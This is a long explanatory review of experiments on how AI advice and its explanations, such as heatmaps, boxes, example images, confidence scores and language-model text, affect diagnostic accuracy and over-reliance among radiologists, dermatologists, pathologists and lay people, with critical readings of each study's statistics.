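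Both kinds of error increased. Clinicians gave unnecessary treatment in 55% of the decisions where none was needed, compared with 40% without AI, and they missed 41% of needed treatments, compared with 31%. Accuracy fell by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 among physicians. It fell by 12 points among clinicians who had never used decision support and by 9 among those who had. Training and experience may give some protection against wrong advice, but Jabbour and colleagues did not test the differences between groups for significance. The survey had no heatmaps, so it repeats the trial's finding about harm but not its test of explanations.

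*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) examined whether the wording of biased AI advice affects clinicians' decisions. 438 clinicians read about men having a mental health emergency and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. Those who saw no AI advice showed no racial or religious bias in their decisions. Others saw advice from a language model that the researchers had trained to favour calling the police when the man was African-American or Muslim. One group saw the model's output as a recommendation to call the police, and another saw it as a flag for risk of violence.

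Among clinicians who saw the biased recommendations, the odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men (95% interval 1.06 to 2.25), and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. Among those who saw the biased flags, neither difference was significant. The ratio for African-American men was 1.12, but its interval (0.76 to 1.65) overlaps heavily with the interval for recommendations, so this comparison alone is weak evidence that the wording mattered. The data on how closely clinicians followed the advice are more convincing. A biased recommendation to call the police multiplied the odds of doing so by 2.82 (1.81 to 4.4), while a biased flag had no detectable effect (0.87, 0.57 to 1.33).

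Neutral wording may not be enough to keep a biased model from misleading clinicians. Adam and colleagues compare their flags to risk scores, since neither tells the clinician what to do. The JAMA trial used such scores, and its participants were still less accurate when the scores were biased.

Warnings are another simple measure. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, ran three experiments with an invented disease. In the first, 175 university students classified tissue samples by whether most cells were dark or light, a task people can do well unaided. The AI gave the wrong answer for all 10 samples (out of 60) that had 40% dark cells. Students made errors on 29% of these samples if they knew nothing about the AI's accuracy, 20% if they had read that 80% of its recommendations were correct, and 13% if they had read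 that 20% were wrong. Neither message made students noticeably worse on the samples where the AI was right.

Vicente and Matute conclude that drawing attention to errors works better than drawing attention to accuracy, but the difference between 13% and 20% was not statistically significant. The "20% wrong" group differed significantly only from the uninformed group, and only in the second half of the misleading samples. The uninformed students followed the AI's mistakes most often, even though they later estimated that it had been wrong 22% of the time, reasonably close to the true figure of 17%.

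A biased tool can continue to affect decisions after people stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute report that people who had worked with a biased AI repeated its errors when they worked alone. In the second of their 2026 experiments, a general warning about errors and bias reduced this effect. In the third, the warning again gave some protection, but people who had help from the biased AI still made more errors than a group that classified the samples without any AI.

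## Do marked regions and example images help doctors read radiographs and scans?

Software generated the heatmaps in the biased-model trial, and it can mark the wrong place even when the model's diagnosis is right. In an experiment published in *Radiology* in November 2024, Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University avoided this problem by having three radiologists prepare the explanations by hand. They compared a box around the abnormal part of a chest radiograph with an example image showing a typical case of the suggested diagnosis.

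The 220 participants were 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often read chest radiographs but have less training in doing so. Most participants were early in their careers, including 166 residents.

### Boxes against example images

Each physician judged eight patients. They read a short history, opened the radiograph and then saw advice from "ChestAId", a simulated tool that the researchers presented as performing about as well as experts. Its advice was right for six patients and wrong for two, chosen at random. One randomly chosen group saw boxes with all the advice. The other group saw the patient's radiograph beside the example image, with a note that the tool had found the two similar. Physicians could accept, edit or discard the suggested diagnosis.

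The researchers call the box a local explanation and the example a global one, because the tool supposedly made all its diagnoses by comparing patients with typical cases. The Radiological Society of North America's article *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* gives the accuracy for each combination. The last row of the table uses the team accuracy formula with p = 0.75, since six of the eight pieces of advice were right.

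| | Boxes | Example images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when advice is right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy when advice is wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Team accuracy if p = 0.75 | 75.5% | 70.5% |

Boxes clearly helped physicians accept correct advice. If both observed differences are real, boxes are the better display for any tool that is right more than a quarter of the time.

The 2.5-point gap on wrong advice was not statistically significant. Judging by the raw counts, boxes could have made physicians anywhere from about 11 points worse to 6 points better at rejecting wrong advice. This range is probably too narrow because each physician gave several answers. The researchers acknowledge that they may have had too few cases with wrong advice to detect a difference.

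About half of the benefit of boxes when the advice was right came from two difficult radiographs. Accuracy was 64% with a box and 46% with an example on a radiograph showing a rib fracture. It was 97% with a box and 80% with an example on one showing a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach has moved up into the chest. Physicians averaged 96.6% with boxes and 92.9% with examples on the other six. A box probably helps most when the abnormality is easy to overlook, because it shows the physician where to look, which an example from another patient does not do.

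When the tool's advice was wrong, which display worked better depended on the radiograph. When the tool labelled a normal radiograph as pneumonia, 39% of physicians who saw an example image got the diagnosis right, compared with 21% of those who saw a box. When it called the rib fracture a lung nodule, 6.5% of those who saw an example image were right, compared with 22% of those who saw a box. Each percentage is based on about 30 physicians.

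### Fast agreement

Prinster and colleagues suspected that boxes worked partly by discouraging physicians from checking. They tested this with a measure they call "simple trust", which is how closely the final diagnosis matched the advice, divided by the seconds the physician spent on the advice. A physician who fully adopts the advice after 10 seconds scores twice as high as one who takes 20. Quick disagreement gives a large negative score, and a slow decision either way gives a score near zero.

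Doctors showed more simple trust in the advice when it came with boxes marking regions than when it came with example images, whether the advice was right or wrong. Chien-Ming Huang, one of the senior authors, told RSNA that this trust could be harmful as well as helpful because it risks over-reliance.

The measure combines agreement with speed, however, and the difference may come mostly from speed. Physicians who received wrong advice were about equally likely to end up with the right diagnosis under both displays, but they took about 20 seconds with boxes and 23.5 with examples. A box takes less time to look at than a second radiograph with a note, so physicians could have checked the advice just as carefully and still scored higher on simple trust. The researchers also describe the measure as "reliance without verification", but timing can't establish whether physicians verified the advice.

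More worryingly, physicians spent hardly any longer on wrong advice than on right advice under either display. By contrast, in *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding*, staff who screened people for tuberculosis in Manila said that they examined a patient more thoroughly when the software's score and heatmap differed from their own assessment. Both accounts could be true, because a disagreement prompts a second look only if the clinician has already formed a different opinion.

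### Displayed confidence

Each piece of ChestAId's advice also came with a confidence score between 65% and 94%. When the advice was right, physicians who were not radiologists did better with boxes than with examples only if the score was high (80% or more), while radiologists did so only if it was low. Prinster and colleagues suggest that a box with a high score is especially persuasive to less specialised doctors, while radiologists are especially sceptical of an example with a low score.

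The pattern is hard to interpret because the researchers changed the explanations along with the confidence score. High-confidence advice came with tight boxes around the abnormality and classic example cases, while low-confidence advice came with looser boxes and subtler examples. Radiologists may have been unimpressed by a subtle example and ignored the number beside it. The scores were also random, so they didn't indicate which advice was wrong, and the experiment can't show how radiologists would use an informative probability.

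Boxes and examples made no significant difference to how useful physicians found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnoses. A hospital that surveyed its doctors to choose between the two displays would therefore probably have missed the 7.5-point difference in accuracy.

### The same radiographs without explanations

Physicians in the Johns Hopkins experiment didn't record a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so their low accuracy when the advice was wrong doesn't show how many of them the tool misled. They also all saw an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done better without one. But the eight radiographs and their advice came from an earlier experiment that had no explanations, so a rough comparison is possible.

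In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave the cases to 138 radiologists and 127 internal and emergency medicine physicians. Human experts had written all the advice, but half of the participants believed it came from an AI system and half from an experienced radiologist. Each participant again received six pieces of right advice and two of wrong advice. Accuracy was about 40 points lower with wrong advice among radiologists and 38 points lower among the other physicians.

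Individuals varied greatly in how they responded to wrong advice. Among the radiologists, 28% rejected both pieces of wrong advice and 28% rejected neither. Among the other physicians, 17% rejected both and 42% rejected neither. If the rest of each group got one of the two cases right, radiologists were correct on about 50% of the cases with wrong advice and the other physicians on about 38%. None of the recorded characteristics, such as years of experience, predicted who would follow wrong advice.

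At Johns Hopkins, accuracy was only about 25% when the advice was wrong, so explanations may have made wrong advice considerably more persuasive. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because participants were not randomly assigned to the experiments and the procedures differed. ChestAId's diagnosis was already filled in when physicians chose to accept or edit it, which alone could encourage agreement.

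The 2021 experiment also shows that opinions about a tool are a poor predictor of its influence. Radiologists rated the same advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but they followed it just as often. Participants were less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their correct ones, so some evidently had doubts that they did not act on. Gaube and colleagues suggest that a tool that displayed the uncertainty of its advice could be most useful to these doctors.

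Two years later, the same group (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations directly in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, using the same cases with 223 new participants. Each physician saw four radiographs with arrows pointing to the abnormality and four without. Arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 points among physicians who were not radiologists, a significant gain, and by 3.4 points among radiologists, which was not significant. Radiologists were already right so often that they had little room to improve, and their clearest gain was on the hardest case.

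The gains of 5.7 and 3.4 points could easily reflect the same underlying effect, and the researchers did not report a test of whether they differed. The title nevertheless implies that only the less specialised doctors benefit. The researchers also recruited 117 and 106 physicians for the two groups, fewer than the 128 they had planned for each.

All the advice in the 2023 experiment was right, so agreeing with it counted as a correct diagnosis. The experiment, like the strep-throat study, could therefore measure under-reliance but not over-reliance. Gaube and colleagues chose this design because they feared that participants who noticed errors among only eight cases would dismiss the tool. They expected that physicians would also have followed wrong advice.

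The Johns Hopkins experiment and the 2023 experiment both suggest that marking the correct region helps doctors accept a correct diagnosis. The experiments are not fully independent, because they used the same eight radiographs, and two of those radiographs account for much of the benefit at Johns Hopkins.

### Boxes when the result is wrong

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, compared wrong AI results with and without boxes. Radiologists at one centre read the same 90 chest radiographs four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. In three sessions, each image carried the label "Normal" or "Abnormal" from an invented AI tool. The tool was wrong on 12 images, labelling four cancers normal and eight healthy patients abnormal.

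The researchers told the radiologists that the AI result would be saved in the patient's record in two of the sessions but not in the third. In one of the two sessions where it would be saved, the tool also drew a box around the suspicious region whenever it reported an abnormality.

| Session | Missed cancers (4 images that the AI called normal) | Unnecessary follow-up (8 images that the AI called abnormal) |
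|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result saved, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result not saved, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result saved, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Radiologists almost never missed these four cancers on their own, but they missed between a fifth and a third of them when the tool wrongly called the image normal.

Bernstein and colleagues conclude that boxes reduce the harm, mainly because missed cancers fell significantly, from 33.0% to 20.7%. But the tool drew boxes only on images it classified as abnormal, so none of these four images had one. The researchers suggest that boxes on the other images saved radiologists effort, leaving them more attention for the images classified as normal. This is possible, but the box session always came last, when the radiologists were reading the images for the fourth time. The improvement was also only two or three readings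 out of 20.

The eight false alarms did have boxes, so they test more directly whether a box helps a radiologist reject a wrong result. Unnecessary follow-up fell from 86.0% to 80.5% with boxes, but the decrease was not significant. The paper nonetheless lists a decrease in false positives among its key points. The rate also fell to 80.5%, a significant decrease, when radiologists saw no boxes but believed that the AI result would not be saved. They may have been reluctant to contradict an AI result that would stay on record.

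When the tool was right about a cancer, radiologists recommended follow-up more often if it showed a box than if it didn't. This result agrees with the experiments on boxes and arrows at Johns Hopkins and by the Gaube group.

The study was a pilot with six readers. All six are listed among the paper's authors, but the researchers had misled them about the study's purpose. One recognized the deception, which left five for the analysis.

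### Neurosurgeons and brain MRI

Explanations drawn by experts show what a display could achieve if the software always marked the right place. One of the better experiments on heatmaps made by software is *Evaluating the clinical utility of artificial intelligence assistance and its explanation* (2024), the study of 35 neurosurgeons described earlier. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked the neurosurgeons to grade gliomas, a kind of brain tumour, and found no significant gain from adding a heatmap to the AI's prediction. The heatmaps were made with SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from several slightly altered copies of the image to remove speckle.

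The model was 88.0% accurate, and the surgeons scored 87.7% with its prediction and 88.5% when they also saw the heatmap. A surgeon who copied every prediction would have done about as well, provided that the model was equally accurate on the 25 scans the surgeons read. To do clearly better, the surgeons would have had to accept the model's correct predictions and catch some of its errors, and the heatmap gave them little help with that. The 0.8-point gain amounts to 7 of the 875 readings, and some of it could come from looking at the scan again, because the surgeons saw the conditions in a fixed order. Ud Din and colleagues report that 31% of the decisions surgeons changed because of the explanation were wrong.

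*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reaches a more favourable conclusion. It combines an experiment in manufacturing with one in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 real chest radiographs, only seven of which contained a lesion. That proportion is closer to ordinary practice than the half in Bernstein's study, but each radiologist could miss a lesion on only seven images.

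### Heatmaps, examples and concepts

Ud Din and colleagues (May 2026) conclude from their review of 51 imaging studies that heatmaps often improve clinicians' opinion of a tool but rarely improve their diagnoses in well-controlled studies. They find example images and concept-based explanations more promising. The example images include counterfactuals, which are versions of the patient's own image altered just enough to change the model's answer. Concept-based explanations describe the model's reasoning in terms that clinicians use, such as anatomical landmarks.

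This seems to conflict with the Johns Hopkins result, in which examples did worse than boxes. The review does not include that experiment, or those by Gaube and Bernstein. It excluded another large experiment because people had designed the explanations by hand. The same rule would also exclude ChestAId's boxes and examples.

The kind of example may explain part of the difference. ChestAId showed physicians one image, chosen to match its suggested diagnosis, and nothing to compare that diagnosis with. The displays that did well in the review gave clinicians cases or evidence to compare. In a study by Cabitza and colleagues, 16 readers saw similar past cases, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In a 2025 study by the same group, ten clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis and judged better when to trust the tool. The advantage may come more from the contrast than from the examples,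 but both studies are too small to establish the advantage or its cause. In a third study in the review, prototypes (typical images the model has learned) raised six clinicians' confidence in wrong predictions as well as right ones.

The review's main evidence for example images is a 2022 experiment by Mertes and colleagues, who randomly assigned 118 people to see counterfactual images or one of two kinds of heatmap. People who saw counterfactuals understood the model better, trusted it more and were more satisfied. But the participants were not medical experts, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether doctors would make better diagnoses.

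Evidence on concept-based explanations also consists mostly of clinicians' opinions. Bashir and colleagues (2025) tested explanations of fetal ultrasound scans with 46 clinicians at six hospitals, who judged them useful in about three-quarters of cases. For prostate MRI, ten radiologists found heatmaps unclear and inaccurate, while seven radiologists in a different study responded well to concept-based explanations and scored lesions more accurately. This suggests that concept-based explanations may work better than heatmaps, but the comparison involves only 17 radiologists and two different study designs.

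More recent studies of highlighted regions disagree. Rezaeian and colleagues (2025) gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations in a breast-cancer task, from a confidence score to a map of the tumour's location and then a more detailed map. The clinicians' diagnoses were less accurate with the more detailed explanations than with the simplest display. But Liu and colleagues (2025) reported from three centres that a tool that explained its output in real time helped clinicians grade narrowing of the carotid artery in the neck on ultrasound.

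Ud Din and colleagues rated eight studies as having a low risk of bias, 13 as moderate and 31 as high. (These add up to 52, although there were 51 studies.) They rated every study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk, and about two-thirds of the studies had ten or fewer.

Three of the eight low-risk studies measured doctors' diagnoses when a tool highlighted part of an image. Heatmaps did not significantly help the neurosurgeons, the emergency physicians described earlier did not change their diagnoses, and the clinicians in the breast-cancer task became less accurate. The other five studies mainly measured how well people understood the explanations, or how much they liked and trusted them.

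## Do explanations help doctors diagnose skin disease?

A box on a radiograph helps partly because it shows the doctor where to look. The lesion is usually obvious in a photograph of a mole, so an explanation has to offer something else, such as the features that make the mole suspicious. Dermatologists have an established vocabulary for those features, but few tools use it. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found 26 papers on explanations for skin-cancer tools. Seventeen used images, most commonly Grad-CAM heatmaps, and eight used written concepts that dermatologists know.

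Tschandl and colleagues started this line of research in 2020 with *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*. They compared a probability for each possible diagnosis, a single probability of malignancy, and similar images from other patients. Participants in that study mostly ignored the explanations, according to Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*. AI advice can still be useful. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* describes two studies in which clinicians chose among several possible diagnoses. AI assistance made them more accurate, and the least experienced gained most.

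### A tool that names the features

Chanda and colleagues built a tool that reaches its diagnosis through features dermatologists recognise. It searches a dermoscopic image (a magnified view of the skin) for signs of melanoma, such as grey patterns or black dots near the lesion's edge, and diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two. To train it, 14 dermatologists marked features on 3,611 images of melanomas and nevi (ordinary moles). The tool lists the features it detected and outlines the region where it found each one. The outlines come from Grad-CAM, but the researchers left out its usual coloured heatmap because dermatologists complained that it hid the lesion.

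This design partly solves a problem with heatmaps, which show where the evidence is but not what it is. It worked better for melanomas than for nevi. The tool's most common reason for calling a lesion a nevus was "melanoma simulator", a category for harmless moles that look like melanoma. Many participants disagreed with this label, which restates the diagnosis without explaining it.

The participants were 116 clinicians, all but one dermatologists or dermatologists in training. They diagnosed the same 15 images three times, at least two weeks apart: first unaided, then with the AI's diagnosis, then with the diagnosis and its explanation. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of nevi that the clinician classified correctly.

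| | No AI | AI diagnosis | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI, all images | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement with the AI when it was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The AI's diagnosis improved accuracy by about six percentage points. Adding an explanation raised it by less than one more point, which was not statistically significant, and some of that gain may have come from clinicians seeing the images for a third time. Explanations had a much larger effect on clinicians' opinions, raising confidence in their own answers by 12% and trust in the AI's decisions by 18% compared with the plain diagnosis. Chanda and colleagues regard this as a benefit because clinicians are more likely to adopt a system they trust.

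But the extra trust was not limited to correct advice. Agreement with wrong advice rose by almost five points, though this increase was not statistically significant (95% interval −1.2 to 10.9). The tool was correct on about 81% of images, which implies that agreement with correct advice rose from roughly 80% to 82%. If both increases are real, these explanations made clinicians somewhat more likely to agree with the tool but no better at spotting its errors. Clinicians also gave the same trust ratings whether the tool reported strong or weak evidence.

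Clinicians who regularly took part in scientific discussions about dermoscopy gained most from the explanations. Those who rarely performed dermoscopy did best with the plain diagnosis, and their accuracy fell most when they saw the explanations. The correlation between experience and benefit was weak (0.2), but it makes sense that a list of technical features would most help someone who can check for them.

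The same group's later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, had a more favourable result. Among 76 dermatologists, balanced accuracy rose significantly, from 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone to 82.7% with explanations added. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The two studies' results are compatible with a real gain of one to three percentage points, which would be worth having if dermatologists did not also agree more often with wrong advice.

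### Comparing four displays

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared several displays in tests on both the public and doctors. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. The detailed figures come from the December 2025 preprint. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article about the published version from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, repeats the main figures for lay people in rounded form.

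In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training learned the standard checklist for melanoma, which includes asymmetry, irregular borders and mixed colours. They then judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a nevus. The AI was right about ten of the photographs. In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians, with an average of six years in practice, entered up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs. They could name any skin disease. The AI was right about 9.5 of the 12 photographs on average.

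The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four displays. The simplest gave the AI's prediction and a confidence score. The others added a heatmap, three similar images with the same diagnosis as the prediction, or a short text by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. Participants either made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice or saw the advice first.

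A separate classifier made the diagnosis. The researchers gave GPT-4V the photograph and the classifier's diagnosis, and instructed it to explain that diagnosis concisely, whether or not it was right. GPT-4V therefore had to justify a fixed conclusion without access to what the classifier had relied on. Even a persuasive and medically accurate explanation could match the classifier's actual basis for the diagnosis only by luck.

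### Lay people

AI advice raised lay people's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. Almost all of the improvement came from nevi (harmless moles), where accuracy rose by 11 points because people mistook fewer of them for cancer. Accuracy on melanomas rose by half a point, which was not significant.

| Display | Change when AI was right | Change when AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
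| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language-model text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The displays come in the same order in every column. Displays that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong, as expected if they differed mainly in how persuasive they were.

There is moderately good evidence that text explanations are more persuasive than the plain prediction. The gap between the effects of right and wrong advice was 11.3 points wider with text (95% interval 1.0 to 21.6), though neither the larger gain from right advice nor the larger loss from wrong advice was significant on its own.

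Text came out ahead overall because the AI was right on five photographs out of six. Compared with the plain prediction, text added 4.8 points when the advice was right and took away a further 6.5 when it was wrong, so text and the plain prediction would do equally well with a tool that was right about 58% of the time. In Zewe's article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the senior researchers, says that AI advice in general hurt lay people more when it was wrong than it helped them when it was right, and that they improved only because the model was very good.

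One of the AI's errors shows how a text explanation can mislead. The classifier had labeled a photograph of a dysplastic nevus, a harmless mole with an unusual appearance, as a melanoma. GPT-4V's explanation included the sentence "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma and this mole may well have been asymmetric, so the explanation could have described the image accurately while supporting the wrong diagnosis. Participants had just learned to look for asymmetry, which probably made the explanation more convincing.

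Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, text still improved lay people's accuracy by about 9 points more than similar images did and about 11 points more than heatmaps did, so lay people evidently did not discount bad text. When the AI was wrong, even well-rated text led to accuracy 12 points lower than well-rated heatmaps did. These comparisons are less certain than the main results because the dermatologists agreed only moderately with one another and the researchers compared many subgroups.

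### Primary care physicians

The physicians' task was much harder. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases, and one of their three diagnoses was right in 16.1%. With AI, these figures rose by 21.5 and 43.5 percentage points.

| Display | Gain, first diagnosis | Gain, any of three |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +25.8 points | +45.0 points |
| Heatmap | +21.6 | +48.8 |
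| Similar images | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| Language-model text | +17.7 | +36.9 |

The safest conclusion is that no explanation clearly improved on the prediction alone, and that text may have been worse. Zewe reports that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone, which is true in this sample if only the first diagnosis counts. They scored 8.1 points lower on that measure with text, but the difference was not significant (the interval ran from 20.7 points lower to 4.4 points higher). If any of the three diagnoses counts, they did best with heatmaps.

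Text did have one apparent advantage, in that the more confident physicians who saw it also tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.49). Without AI, confidence had almost no relation to accuracy (0.08). Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians were wary of the text and so thought harder about their answers. However, the correlation of 0.49 and its reported p-value of 0.010 imply that the result is based on only about 26 physicians.

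### Did the physicians resist wrong advice?

When the AI was wrong, physicians' accuracy barely changed under any display. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resisted the errors, and Zewe writes that they "caught" them. In Zewe's article, Xu explains that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI's explanation against it, while a lay person may use the explanation to form an opinion.

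The accuracy figures are weak evidence for this. Physicians were right only 11.5% of the time on their own. If the cases with wrong advice were about as hard as the rest, following that advice every time would have lowered their accuracy by only 11.5 points. Lay people started at about 70%, so their accuracy could have fallen much further. Xu's account also fits the figures poorly, since the diagnosis physicians had in mind was usually wrong.

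Over-reliance can also leave accuracy unchanged when a task has many possible answers. Suppose a patient has Lyme disease, the physician first thinks it is ringworm, and the AI suggests psoriasis. If the physician switches to psoriasis, the advice has changed the diagnosis, but both diagnoses are wrong. Researchers can detect this only by counting how often physicians adopt the AI's wrong diagnosis. The lay experiment had only two possible answers, so anyone who switched to the AI's wrong answer gave up a correct one.

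The physicians may also have rejected some wrong advice simply because they were reluctant to put the AI's diagnosis first. Copying the AI's prediction every time would have made the first diagnosis right in about 79% of cases, but physicians using the AI got it right in only 33%. Even if the AI was right in every case they got right, they put the correct diagnosis first in at most about 42% of the cases where the AI was right. On this evidence, under-reliance was the larger problem.

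Other studies give little reason to think that expertise reliably protects doctors from following wrong advice. The dermatologists in Chanda's experiment agreed with 63% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when it gave no explanation and 68% when it did, although they knew far more about skin than a typical primary care physician. Some would have made the same mistakes without the AI, so not all of this agreement is over-reliance. Many radiologists in the 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues also followed wrong advice.

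Xu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of expertise from that of task difficulty by giving 320 medical students the same cases as the physicians. They called participants "deferential" if all their correct answers were on cases the AI also got right. The share of deferential participants was an estimated 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (interval 0.4 to 13.0).

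The label is a poor measure of deference, though, because each participant saw only two or three cases with wrong advice. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance (0.885 × 0.885) of missing both of two such cases and being labeled deferential. For a lay person who ignored the AI and was right 70% of the time, the chance would be about 9%. The label therefore depends heavily on how much people know, and students may have met the definition more often because they knew less.

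This also weakens another of the study's findings. Deferential participants were less accurate than the others without AI help, and the researchers conclude that the people who most need help are the most easily misled. That may be true, but the definition of deferential would produce some of this pattern even if everyone ignored the AI, because weaker participants are more likely to misjudge every case where the AI's advice was wrong.

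### Advice before or after the first diagnosis

Seeing the AI's advice first might anchor a doctor to its diagnosis. In this half of the experiment, participants gave an answer with the advice on the screen, then reconsidered it with the advice hidden. Among both lay people and physicians, their final answers were about as accurate as those of participants who had made a diagnosis before seeing the advice.

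The argument for having doctors diagnose first rests mainly on the share of physicians labelled deferential. Among those who saw language-model text, this share was 19.0 percentage points higher when the advice came before their own diagnosis. Columbia DBMI describes this as a weak point in physicians' resistance to errors, and Xu and colleagues call their results on order "clear evidence" for having clinicians commit to a diagnosis first.

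The evidence is much weaker than that, because the study divided 153 physicians among eight combinations of display and order, an average of 19 in each. In a group that small, a 19-point difference is about four people, and with such an unreliable label, chance could easily produce it. The text group also had the largest increase of the four. Among lay people, the average increase was 8.4 points and was not significant for any display.

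Asking doctors for a diagnosis before showing them the advice may still be sensible, since it takes little effort and gives them an opinion to compare with the advice. But it can entrench a mistaken first impression, and the review by Jackson and colleagues includes one study in which clinicians did better when they saw the advice first.

### Skin tone and the accuracy of the tool

Many skin conditions look different on light and dark skin, and doctors often diagnose them less accurately on dark skin. Xu and colleagues trained their classifiers with methods designed to reduce this disparity, and showed participants equal numbers of light-skinned and dark-skinned patients. With AI, the accuracy gap between light and dark skin fell from 3.2 to 1.7 percentage points among lay people and from 4.6 to 2.9 among physicians.

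These reductions are encouraging but uncertain. The physicians' gap was not statistically significant with or without AI. The lay people's gap was significant before the advice but not after it, though the change in the gap was not significant when tested directly.

The accuracy of the tool may matter more than the display. Xu and colleagues compare their results with those of *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh et al., 2024), an earlier experiment that gave primary care physicians tools of different accuracy. The disparity between skin tones shrank with a tool that was 84% accurate, much as it did in Xu and colleagues' study, but grew with one that was 47% accurate. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians are more likely to accept a wrong prediction when the case is hard for them, as images of dark skin often are.

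In testing, the later study's classifier for the physicians' task had a balanced accuracy of 47.8% on the four main diseases, close to the accuracy of Groh's weaker tool. The advice physicians saw was right about 79% of the time because the researchers selected the photographs to reach that figure. In a clinic, without that selection, the classifier would be wrong far more often. The physicians' gains would probably be smaller, and the gap between light and dark skin might widen.

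## Do explanations and confidence cues help pathologists?

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of stained tissue, and some now read these as digital scans. At a resolution of a quarter of a micrometre per pixel, a scan of tissue 15 mm square contains 3.6 billion pixels, so software usually cuts it into small tiles, scores each tile and combines the scores into one answer. The pathologist may see a map coloured tile by tile, a count of cells or a grade. *Artificial intelligence in genitourinary pathology*, a 2025 review, also includes cues that the tool is unsure or declines to answer.

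### How an error reaches the screen

| Step | Possible error | What the pathologist would see |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting tissue | The selection leaves out the area that matters | No score or colour on that area |
| Scoring a tile | Harmless tissue scores as tumour, or the reverse | A wrongly coloured tile, which the pathologist can check by zooming in |
| Combining tiles | Many harmless tiles outweigh a few tumour tiles | A negative answer, perhaps beside a few bright tiles |
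| Applying a cut-off | A borderline total falls on the wrong side | A definite diagnosis, with no sign that it was close unless the score is visible |
| Drawing the map | The colours do not match what affected the answer | A plausible map beside an answer that rests on something else |

The simplest way to combine tile scores is to average them. Suppose 10 of a slide's 1,000 tiles contain tumour and score 0.95, while the other 990 score 0.05. The average is 0.059, so the tool classifies the slide as negative even though it scored every tile sensibly. A map of the tile scores would reveal the tumour to a pathologist who looked at it, but a display with only the final answer would not.

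Other models learn an attention weight for each tile, which sets how much the tile contributes to the combined result. Developers often display these weights as a map, but a large weight doesn't show whether the tile counted for or against cancer. *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* tested such models by altering patches of tissue and observing how the prediction changed. Models trained to detect the spread of breast cancer could overlook small tumours, and their attention maps often highlighted regions that did not directly influence the prediction.

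Cell counts can be wrong even when every marked cell is labelled correctly. In a hypothetical sample of 200 tumour cells and 800 other cells, the true tumour share is 20%. If the software finds all the tumour cells but misses half of the others, it reports 200 out of 600, or 33%. A pathologist checking the marks would find no mislabelled cells, and would have to notice the unmarked ones to catch the error.

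### Liver cancer

Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, tested a tool that distinguishes the two most common cancers that start in the liver, hepatocellular carcinoma and cholangiocarcinoma. Eleven pathologists at Stanford read the same 80 slides twice, at least two weeks apart. They used the tool for half of the slides in the first session and the other half in the second. For each assisted slide, they uploaded one or more cropped patches of tumour. The tool returned a probability for each cancer and heatmaps of the tissue most consistent with each.

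The pathologists were right on 89.8% of slides without the tool and 91.4% with it, a non-significant difference of 14 correct diagnoses in 880 readings. The paper emphasizes a significant gain among nine pathologists with "well-defined experience levels". The two it left out belonged to the only subgroup whose accuracy fell with the tool, from 96.9% to 93.1%, so excluding them was bound to make the tool look better.

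The average change is small because two large, opposite effects mostly cancel out. Kiani and colleagues used tumour grade to measure difficulty, since grade 3 tumours look least like the tissue they came from.

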